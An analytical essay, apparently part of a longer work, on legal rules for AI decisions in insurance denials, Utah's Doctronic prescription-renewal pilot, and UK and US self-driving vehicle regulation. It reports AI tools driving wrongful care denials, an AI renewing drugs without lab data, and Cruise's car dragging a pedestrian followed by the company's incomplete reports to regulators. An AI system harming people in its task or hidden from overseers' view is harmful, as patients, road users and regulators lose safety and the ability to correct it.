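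People in a laboratory, however, usually see only the information the experimenter provides. A caseworker can telephone the claimant to learn more, and this ability should be a human's greatest advantage. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment found its set-up relevant to their jobs, but they objected to the choice of applicant characteristics and the format of the AI's advice, and doubted that software could grade an interview. Field trials like those in Wisconsin and Utah avoid some of these problems, though their results are specific to the courts studied. The judge in one state was more lenient than the recommendations, while the judges in the other were far harsher.

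Researchers also tend to choose tasks with a known answer, because otherwise they could not score the participants. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) explains why this matters more with general-purpose AI. Someone testing a facial recognition system can check whether two photographs show the same person, and the result is useful to the next police force that uses the system for the same task. If a language model summarises a witness statement, every sentence could be true and the summary could still mislead an investigator by leaving out the detail that clears a suspect. Two experienced officers might disagree about whether the omission was an error, and without ground truth nobody can calculate *e* or tell whether the officer who checked the summary improved it.

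## The physician's signature: insurance denials and prescription renewals

Since 1 January 2025, a California health insurer that wants to refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary has needed a licensed professional to make that decision, even if its software makes fewer mistakes. Utah, by contrast, has agreed to let a company's AI renew prescriptions. Physicians approve every renewal at first, but later they will check only samples.

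Both states started from the same decider requirement, a professional licence. A licence certifies competence and does not connect the physician to voters, so the constitutional objections to replacing a German official hardly apply to physicians. Medicine should therefore be one of the easier places to exchange a decider requirement for an output requirement.

### California's rule for denials

Insurers call their check on medical necessity *utilization review*. It can happen before treatment, when a physician asks the insurer for permission (*prior authorization*), or afterwards, when the bill arrives. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) covers both. Insurers may use AI in the process, but the software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision,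 and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

The Act also regulates the software itself, which must take account of the individual patient and may not rely solely on group data. Insurers must periodically review the software's performance to make it as accurate and reliable as they can, and state regulators may inspect it. These output requirements are loose because the Act sets no maximum error rate. The ban on automated decisions lists denials, delays and changes but not approvals, and insurers can take this as permission to let software approve care on its own.

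For more than two decades, California had allowed only licensed professionals to make such denials, but events at the insurer Cigna suggested that this was not enough. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation of a system called PxDx. The software compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. If they did not match, it passed the claim to a company physician to reject. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's physicians rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, averaging 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna physician said that rejecting a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

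Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting software for common, inexpensive tests, and that since the patients had already had the tests, nobody went without care. That is a fair point about health, but some patients had to pay for the tests themselves. Customers sued in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 rejections take 100 hours. If the physicians had spent five minutes on each file, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or about 75 physicians working full time for the two months. Requiring physicians to read each file therefore makes denials more expensive, and an insurer will probably stop rejecting small claims if the physician's time costs more than the test. This protects patients even if the physicians never spot a mistake.

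A physician who signs a denial in one second cannot have caught an error that required opening the file, exercised any discretion, or understood the reasons well enough to explain them. The signature only identifies someone whose licence a medical board could in theory act against, although the customers sued the company. SB 1120 improves on this by specifying what the physician must consider, but it sets no minimum review time and does not require insurers to publish how long their reviews take. A regulator would therefore have to check computer logs to find out whether anyone had opened the files.

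### What appeals reveal about denials

In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, in Minnesota. They alleged that the company relied on predictions from a program called nH Predict to stop paying for care that the patients' physicians considered necessary. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used the program, which drew on records of earlier patients, to estimate how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital.

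UnitedHealth says that the tool only guides its staff and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria. But reporters at the medical news site STAT found that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. An employee with that target has little room to disagree with the software. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let the breach-of-contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions, so it may have created a decider requirement for itself.

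The lawsuit's best-known figure is an alleged error rate of 90 percent, which the plaintiffs took from the share of appealed denials that were reversed. They also alleged that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. On those figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The overall error rate could then be anywhere from 0.18 percent, if the other 99,800 denials were all correct, to 99.98 percent, if they were all wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90 percent far too high for denials in general. But many people with strong cases are too ill to appeal, or don't know that they can.

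Appeals are more common in Medicare Advantage as a whole. These private plans cover about half of the people in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. According to the health policy organisation KFF, the plans refused 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023. Patients or their physicians appealed 11.7 percent of the refusals. The plans at least partly reversed 81.7 percent of the appealed refusals, or about 9.6 percent of all refusals. A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was careless, because the physician may have sent a missing document with the appeal.

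A random sample gives a better estimate of how often insurers wrongly refuse care because it includes people who never complained. For a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department had experts re-examine a random sample of 250 prior authorization refusals by large Medicare Advantage insurers. Thirteen percent of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That error rate is much lower than the reversal rates suggest, but it is still about one refusal in eight. Neither SB 1120 nor the lawsuits require such a sample, although an insurer would find it harder to satisfy an examiner who drew one every year than to find a physician who signs refusals faster.

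### Other states and Medicare

Several states have passed laws similar to California's. Texas bars software from wholly or partly making an adverse decision in utilization review. Maryland's law follows California's wording closely, while Nebraska's only forbids insurers to make AI the sole basis of a denial. Arizona's describes the physician's work in the most detail. Since July 2026, it has required a medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually, use independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Cigna's batches of 50 would clearly breach that rule, but an insurer could still appear to comply by having its physicians open each file briefly before agreeing with the software.

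The federal government's WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run for six years. It extends prior authorization, which used to be rare in traditional Medicare, to a short list of services, including skin substitutes and some nerve stimulators. Technology companies screen the requests with AI. A licensed clinician must make any refusal, but the pilot's payment arrangement creates an incentive that works against that safeguard.

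Medicare pays these companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for measures of quality, so a clinician who refuses a request helps the employer earn money. Providers can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and Medicare can audit the companies. Those checks probably matter more than the clinician's licence, because a licence does not remove the incentive to refuse.

### How Utah's AI renews a prescription

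A patient knows when an insurer refuses a treatment, but may take the wrong medicine for months before noticing anything. Appeals would therefore reveal few of the errors made by a system that approves prescriptions, so Utah has to look for those errors itself.

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it suspend particular rules for companies testing new technology, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. One of these companies is Doctronic, a New York start-up. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the company's terms. Despite the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. It runs for 12 months, and the office can extend it once for up to another 12. The service went live in December, according to Axios' *Utah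 permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026).

Suppose a man in rural Utah is about to run out of atorvastatin, a cholesterol medicine. He proves his identity online and photographs the label on his pill bottle. The system checks a national database of dispensed prescriptions and passes his case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Otherwise, he answers questions about whether the medicine is working and about side effects, allergies, new illnesses, recent laboratory tests and anything else he takes. If his answers fit the system's guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The service costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

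The system must pass the case to a physician if the answers conflict, the case is complicated or there are signs of a complication from the medicine. The man can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI. The system may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. After a limited number of renewals, the man has to see a clinician in person or by video.

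The list of about 190 medicines includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives. It originally also included flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, and blood thinners such as apixaban. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) said the list excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine whose dose physicians adjust using blood tests. The memorandum also proposed requiring current laboratory values before the system could keep renewing apixaban.

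The agreement reduces physicians' involvement in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the AI has made it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

Doctronic must report how often the AI approves requests and how often physicians agree with it, but the company's regulatory agreement sets no required level for either rate. The Utah Department of Commerce's April 2026 *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* says the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the second phase. Officials therefore have to decide what is safe enough after seeing the results, which makes it easier to accept whatever the results are.

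Published accounts also describe the phases differently. Nonalgorithmic describes the limits of 250 and 1,000 as applying to requests within each group of medicines instead of to patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians will check only 10 percent of cases in the second phase. These differences greatly affect how much the early reviews can prove.

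### What 250 patients can prove

Suppose physicians review one renewal for each of the first 250 patients and find no errors. The AI could still make errors on other renewals. If it gets a share *p* of renewals wrong, the chance of 250 correct ones in a row is (1 − *p*)^250. An AI that makes one error in a hundred renewals has about an 8 percent chance of passing this test.

To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually look for the rate at which such a result would have only a 5 percent chance:

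(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, the upper limit on the error rate after 250 clean cases is about 3/250, or 1.2 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot rule out a rate as high as 12,000 errors per million renewals.

| Cases without an error | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors it allows in a million renewals |
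|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 2,400 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Whether 12,000 errors are too many depends on how harmful they are. Renewing a vitamin unnecessarily does little harm, but a patient who keeps taking a blood thinner after developing a bleeding ulcer may die. Reviewers would need to check 300,000 renewals without finding a fatal error to show, with the same confidence, that such errors occur in fewer than one renewal in 100,000.

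The rule also assumes that later cases will resemble the ones reviewed. The list has 190 medicines, so 250 patients average little more than one per medicine, and most patients will probably take one of the few most common ones. The test could provide excellent evidence about atorvastatin and none about a rarely used heart drug. If Doctronic instead has physicians review 250 requests in each group of medicines, as Nonalgorithmic describes, the 1.2 percent limit applies to each group separately, which is much more useful.

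Reviewers can also miss errors in the cases they check. If they catch only 40 percent of errors, the rate assumed earlier for reviewers in a welfare office, then finding none in 250 cases is consistent with a true error rate of up to 3 percent. The result also applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Doctronic's proposal includes regular updates and further training of the AI on clinical results, but it counts patients from the start of the pilot and does not restart the count after a major update.

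The third phase could produce much stronger evidence if many people use the service. Reviewing 5% of a million renewals would mean 50,000 reviews, and if reviewers found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to about 60 in a million. But patients would already have received their medicines by the time of the review, so a reviewer who found a mistake could only try to reach the patient before it did harm.

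### Results and objections in 2026

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter dated 20 April 2026 and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board recommended suspending the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that each renewal calls for a fresh clinical judgment, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Department of Commerce refused the next day, noting that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that medical professionals had examined the plan before the launch. It described the board's role as advisory.

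Its reply defended the pilot by citing physician review, which the pilot requires in its first phase but is designed to eventually drop. That review protects the first patients, but it cannot show that later patients will be safe without it.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave its own update in the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. In cases where physicians had disagreed with the AI, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

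ACDIS reported in *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* that after five months, the AI had recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a physician. Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that physicians still reviewed every order in July and that the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. None of the five AI specialists on the board overseeing the pilot was a doctor.

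In October, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER published the fullest figures, from data that Doctronic had given the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, people made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. The company reports 97 percent agreement with physicians and no adverse events. But in 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety concerns.

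The rule of three assumes that no events occurred, but the pilot recorded 13 safety concerns. If they came from about 600 completed renewals, the rate is around 2.2 percent, or 22,000 per million. If they came from all 2,317 requests, it is about 0.6 percent, or 5,600 per million. A safety concern does not always mean an injury, and a physician who reviews a renewal before it goes out can stop it. In the third phase, however, nobody would look at 90 to 95 percent of such cases.

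The absence of adverse events is also weak evidence. For 600 renewals, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.5 percent on the rate of adverse events, even if Doctronic hears about every one. The agreement requires it to report only those of which it "becomes aware", and a patient who ends up in hospital may not think to tell the company that renewed the prescription.

Utah has responded to some of the criticism. The May memorandum proposed removing flecainide and similar heart drugs. Before renewing a blood thinner, the system would have to ask about signs of bleeding, planned operations and interacting medicines, and call a physician after any worrying answer. Patients would also have to see a physician after about 90 days, then twice a year. The proposal would in effect restore part of the decider requirement for these drugs.

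Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's results for the state. This is better than relying on Doctronic's own physicians and reports, although volunteers without an auditor's powers may not be able to demand everything they need. In October the state also announced new pilots with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). One lets an AI issue first prescriptions for acne, but doctors must review every case (KLIF, 2026, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*).

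### Agreement with physicians and benefit to patients

Nearly all the evidence so far measures how often the AI and a physician reach the same decision. Before the launch, Doctronic gave the state a study of 500 urgent-care cases, in which its treatment plans matched the physicians' 99.2 percent of the time. Medical Economics (2026) reported that officials said the study had informed their decision. The diagnoses matched in only 81 percent of cases, and two of the company's founders co-wrote the study. The patients also had new complaints, and treating those is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a medicine.

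An AI and a reviewing physician can agree on most renewals and still harm patients. Suppose a woman has taken the same dose of levothyroxine for three years, feels well, reports no side effects and has a valid prescription. The AI renews it, and the physician, who reads the same answers, agrees. But a recent blood test in her own doctor's files shows that the dose is now too high, which can weaken her bones and disturb her heartbeat. Neither the AI nor the physician saw the test, and because they agreed, the case counts as a success in the agreement rate.

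Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026 raised this problem, according to Nonalgorithmic. They found no evidence in the public documents that the system has access to a patient's laboratory results or physicians' notes, and it cannot escalate a case because of data it does not have. The American College of Physicians (ACP) likewise warned that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

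Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, since the AI may have flagged a drug interaction that a hurried physician missed. Automation bias can also raise the agreement rate without improving any decision, so Doctronic could have physicians decide some cases before seeing the AI's answer. A panel with access to the full medical record could then judge the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements.

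The state considered requiring access to health records but decided against it. Its memorandum recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and ask those who decline why. About 22 percent of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider, and a strict rule might exclude the people who need the service most. The office also noted that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. A covering physician may approve a queue of requests with little review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many medicines without reaching the prescriber.

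This is a good argument against comparing the AI with an ideal physician. But the office conceded that a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency physician can examine one. It also acknowledged that recent test results matter most in treating chronic illness, which is what the pilot is for. Settling the matter would require measuring how many mistakes ordinary renewals contain, which the pilot's phases do not include.

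Even a correct renewal benefits a patient only if they would otherwise have gone without the medicine or lost time and money getting it. The memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. But people stop taking medicines for many reasons, including cost and side effects, and quicker renewals address only some of them. A quicker renewal may also do harm if it replaces an appointment at which a physician would have found something new. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the licensing board, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, their medical situation has often changed.

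A randomised trial could weigh these effects against each other. Researchers would offer the service to a random half of patients whose prescriptions were about to expire, and the other half would renew in the usual way. After a year, they would compare the groups' days without medicine, blood pressure or blood sugar, and need for hospital care. The AI's rate of agreement with physicians does not show whether the service improves patients' health. In its three-month update, the office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of these outcomes for later phases.

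### Who answers for a wrong renewal

When a physician wrongly renews a medicine, the patient can sue the physician and complain to the licensing board, and the physician's insurer normally pays any damages. Utah had to decide how much of this would apply to an AI. The agreement does not change an injured patient's right to sue Doctronic, and the company has malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI. If claims raise its premiums, the company has a financial reason to avoid errors even when no physician is reviewing the AI's renewals.

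Doctronic's terms of service worked against this. In May the state found a clause saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and another capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* article, published more than three months later, still reported terms that capped damages, required individual arbitration and denied that the service creates a physician–patient relationship.

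A physician's name may also remain on a prescription that the AI has renewed. In the agreement, the licensing division promises not to discipline a physician just for being the named prescriber, provided the physician relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. This is fairer than blaming someone who had no part in the decision, but it means the named physician bears little responsibility, much like the doctors named on Cigna's rejections. The state also released Doctronic from the usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. The company must log the AI's decisions for review, but a patient's lawyer might have to go through arbitration to see the log.

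Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts have not decided whether the company bears the same responsibility as a physician, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Federal law adds another uncertainty. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought permission from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices.

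Utah's strongest sanction is to end the agreement, which it can do at any time and for any reason. This would remove the legal protection for every renewal the AI makes, whereas suspending a physician's licence stops only one person. It would not help a patient already injured by a wrong renewal, who would still have to win a claim against the company.

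## Self-driving vehicles: a safety standard in place of a driver

Human drivers' mistakes are much better recorded than mistakes in ordinary prescription renewals. Police and insurers log crashes, and statisticians estimate how far people drive. Dividing the number of crashes by that distance gives a human crash rate to compare with a machine's.

A driving licence is a decider requirement. It keeps untested people off the road and gives the police somebody to prosecute when a car runs a red light. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* frees the driver from blame for how an automated vehicle drives, in exchange for a safety standard and a company that answers for the vehicle.

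### From the driver to a company

A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is watching the road, ready to step in at once. Officials apply the test to particular places and conditions, so a car could pass for dry motorways and fail for city streets in snow.

If a man switches on such a feature on the motorway and starts reading, and the car hits a motorcyclist while changing lanes, he commits no offence through the way the car drove. In an ordinary car, he could be charged with careless or dangerous driving, but under the Act he is a *user-in-charge*, someone who is in a position to take control but has not. For other purposes, the law still treats him as the driver. He must be sober and licensed, and he may not use a car that is obviously in a dangerous state. He is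 also responsible for unpaid tolls and, if he walks away from the car, for where it is parked.

His immunity can end mid-journey. The car may issue a *transition demand*, which requires him to take over within a set period. When that period ends, he is liable for the driving again. Regulators must make the period long enough for him to get ready, and the car must handle the situation safely if he does nothing. Both requirements are important because someone who has been reading for an hour is poorly prepared to take over in a situation the software could not manage. If the period is too short, he becomes another of Elish's moral crumple zones, liable for a failure he had little chance to prevent.

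Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the test. If the vehicle can travel with nobody on board able to take control, as a robotaxi does, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and respond to problems. Both must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. The Act therefore keeps a decider requirement but moves it from the person at the wheel to the companies responsible for the vehicle.

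### Authorisation, monitoring and sanctions

The transport secretary authorises vehicles, and the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) assigns the work to the Vehicle Certification Agency. Once the vehicles are on the road, the government must monitor their general performance and publish a report every year. It can demand documents and interviews from the companies, and search their premises with a warrant.

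Many driving offences depend on the driver's state of mind, which a car does not have. The Act therefore defines a "traffic infraction" as anything the vehicle does that would be an offence if a person had been in control and nothing could be proved about that person's state of mind. The transport secretary can order changes, impose a fine, or suspend the authorisation after a single infraction. The company may also have to compensate other road users, even for inconvenience or annoyance.

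Separate inspectors look into the causes of incidents without assigning blame, as their counterparts do for aviation, railways and shipping. Engineers are probably more candid with an investigator who is not building a case against them. Regulators and courts have to establish blame independently.

Very little of this is in operation. The Act's provisions on authorisation, responsible companies, inspectors and immunity were not in force in June 2026, and the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) gives late 2027 as the target. The department's call for evidence on the details closed in March 2026, and the government had not responded some months later, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons in *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*.

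In the meantime, companies can apply to run pilots without a safety driver. They must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They must also notify officials of collisions and other reportable events within 24 hours. Since 15 May 2026, they have also been able to apply for a permit to carry passengers.

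London's first robotaxi service, which Uber and the British company Wayve opened to paying passengers on 3 September 2026, did not use that route. Its cars were licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles. As Popa explained in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026), this licence requires a driver who is ready to intervene and who stays legally responsible even while the software is driving. No operator in London had then completed even the first stage of the driverless permit. The drivers were still in the cars on 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026), so they still carried the responsibility that the Act is meant to lift from people in their position.

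### Germany's supervisor and California's notices

Germany legalised driverless vehicles in approved areas in 2021 but requires each one to have a *technical supervisor*, who must be a natural person. The supervisor does not steer and need not watch the vehicle all the time. If a delivery van blocks the lane and the only way past is over a solid line, the vehicle can stop and propose a manoeuvre, which the supervisor approves or rejects. The supervisor can also switch the vehicle off, and must contact the passengers if the vehicle has brought itself to a halt.

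As with the German tax offices' filter, a person deals only with the cases the software passes on. The weakness is also the same, because a vehicle that misjudges a situation without detecting the error does not alert anyone. Britain's Act instead makes a licensed company responsible for detecting and handling problems, and leaves the duties of its staff to regulations and licence conditions.

California let driverless taxis onto its streets before it had a way to ticket them. In September 2025 police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and had to let it go, because a traffic ticket required a human driver. A law that took effect in July 2026 lets an officer issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must pass it on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours. The statute attaches no fine to the notice, so any penalty depends on what the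 DMV does with the company's permit. A notice can still matter more than a ticket, which corrects at most one driver, because an illegal U-turn by one Waymo may reveal a fault that engineers can fix in every car running the same software.

### How safe is careful and competent?

The British Act requires safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads safer than they would otherwise be. In June 2026 the government consulted on a draft of these principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft adopts the standard of a competent and careful driver. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had earlier put forward this standard and two alternatives: a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer overall than the average driver.

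The choice matters because the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If those drivers covered 10 percent of all miles and caused 55 percent of injury crashes, everyone else would have half the average crash rate, with 45 percent of the crashes over 90 percent of the miles. A vehicle 30 percent safer than average would then meet the third standard but fail the first.

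The government decided against a numerical standard, though some people had suggested one, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Small British pilots will not produce enough data for statistically meaningful results for some years. Crash risk varies between types of road, and some police forces' records have been unreliable. Collision statistics are also only available after the transport secretary has had to decide whether to authorise the vehicle.

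The draft relies on behaviour instead. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and interacting safely with emergency services. Two government agencies have adapted the driving examiners' framework for use on software. Authorisation will therefore be rather like a driving test, and the crash figures will come later, in the annual report.

This is a sensible way to start, but it depends on the government's assumption that if each vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, the fleet will be as safe as they are. A short test works for people because a learner who handles a busy roundabout well can usually be trusted to notice someone lying in the road. But software can drive impeccably for hours and then make a mistake that no learner would.

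### Waymo's crash record

Most of the evidence on outcomes comes from Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Alphabet. The peer-reviewed comparison that the British government cites covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver, up to January 2025. Waymo's cars were in 85 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance. They were also in 92 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 82 percent fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists.

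The researchers sorted crashes into eleven types. Injury-causing collisions between vehicles at intersections fell most, by 96 percent (95 percent confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent). The interval for serious injuries is much wider, from 39 to 99 percent, because Waymo had few of these crashes.

Even the low end would be a large improvement on the average driver, but it might not satisfy the British standard. If careful drivers crash half as often as the average, as in the example above, an 85 percent reduction means Waymo crashes 70 percent less often than they do, but a 39 percent reduction means it crashes about 22 percent more often.

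Waymo's own staff conducted the study, and several objections concern its figures for human drivers. People often fail to report minor crashes, whereas Waymo has to report them, so the researchers must estimate how many human crashes are missing. If their estimate is too high, Waymo looks safer than it is. The result also depends on which crashes are counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles, which found 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury but only 55 percent fewer crashes reported to the police.

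Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and modern brakes and sensors prevent crashes whoever is driving. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles tested this by adding a comparison with recent human-driven cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results:

| Waymo compared with | Fewer property-damage claims | Fewer bodily-injury claims |
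|---|---|---|
| All human-driven cars | 88% | 92% |
| Recent human-driven cars with driver assistance | 86% | 90% |

The age of the cars therefore explains very little. Insurers also have their own reasons to record claims accurately, although Waymo supplied data for this study too.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crashes that human drivers and driverless cars have, so it doesn't need mileage data. It covers all the companies that must report driverless crashes to the federal government. If 30 in 100 human crashes are of one type and only 10 in 100 driverless crashes are, the software is probably better at avoiding that type. The results are consistent with Waymo's. But a fleet with 20 crashes and a fleet with 200 could have the same mix, so the method cannot show that driverless cars crash less.

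None of these figures comes from Britain. The draft principles would require any comparison with human drivers to use similar places and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's benchmark of ordinary American drivers meets neither condition. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee doubts that the American results will carry over to London's complex streets. It also heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when the robotaxis arrived and who questioned the companies' safety claims.

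### How many miles without a death?

Deaths are much harder to assess than injuries because they are so rare. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more often than people do. Americans then suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation is the rule of three, already applied to Utah's prescriptions, run backwards:

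3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

If self-driving cars drove 275 million miles without a death, researchers could be 95 percent confident that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

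Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before selling rides. Waymo has since driven much of the required distance while selling rides. It reported 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026. If both totals count the same kind of miles and Waymo kept up that pace, it would have reached 275 million in the summer of 2026.

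But the calculation assumes that nobody dies. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle was killed. Waymo was plainly not at fault. The death counts all the same, because the human rate also includes crashes in which a driver did nothing wrong. Each death raises the mileage needed:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million |
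|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

The benchmark also changes over time. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, and at the 2022 rate of 1.34, a record without deaths would need only 224 million miles. All these rates include fast rural roads, where crashes are deadlier than on the city streets where Waymo did most of its early driving. Waymo has also updated its software many times, so its miles were not all driven by the same version.

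A regulator who wants to act within a few years therefore has to infer deaths from injuries. This is reasonable because the crashes that Waymo avoids most often, at intersections and with pedestrians, are among those that kill people. But the inference would miss a rare fault that kills without first causing many injuries.

Few other fields are as well suited as self-driving vehicles to legislation that replaces an accountable human with a safety standard. It is far easier to establish whether a car hit a cyclist than whether a claimant had "good cause". Police, hospitals and insurers learn of most serious crashes without relying on the company. An injured cyclist can also claim against a business with far more money than most drivers, so victims benefit from the exchange as long as the business survives.

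### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked hard but ran her over. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries, and the human driver fled.

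Cruise met California's DMV the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended with the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired found that Cruise's staff had planned to rely on the video to show what happened, had trouble with their internet connection, and did not mention the dragging aloud. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

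Cruise later paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxi services, and $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency over its incomplete reports. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a further $500,000 fine. General Motors, which had spent about $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis the following month.

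A crash count would have shown one collision, started by a human driver in another car, but not the seconds in which the software made the woman's injuries worse. Regulators needed the full recording to find that fault, and Cruise held the recording. An output requirement for vehicles therefore depends on companies to report their worst failures honestly, even though those are the failures they have most reason to hide.

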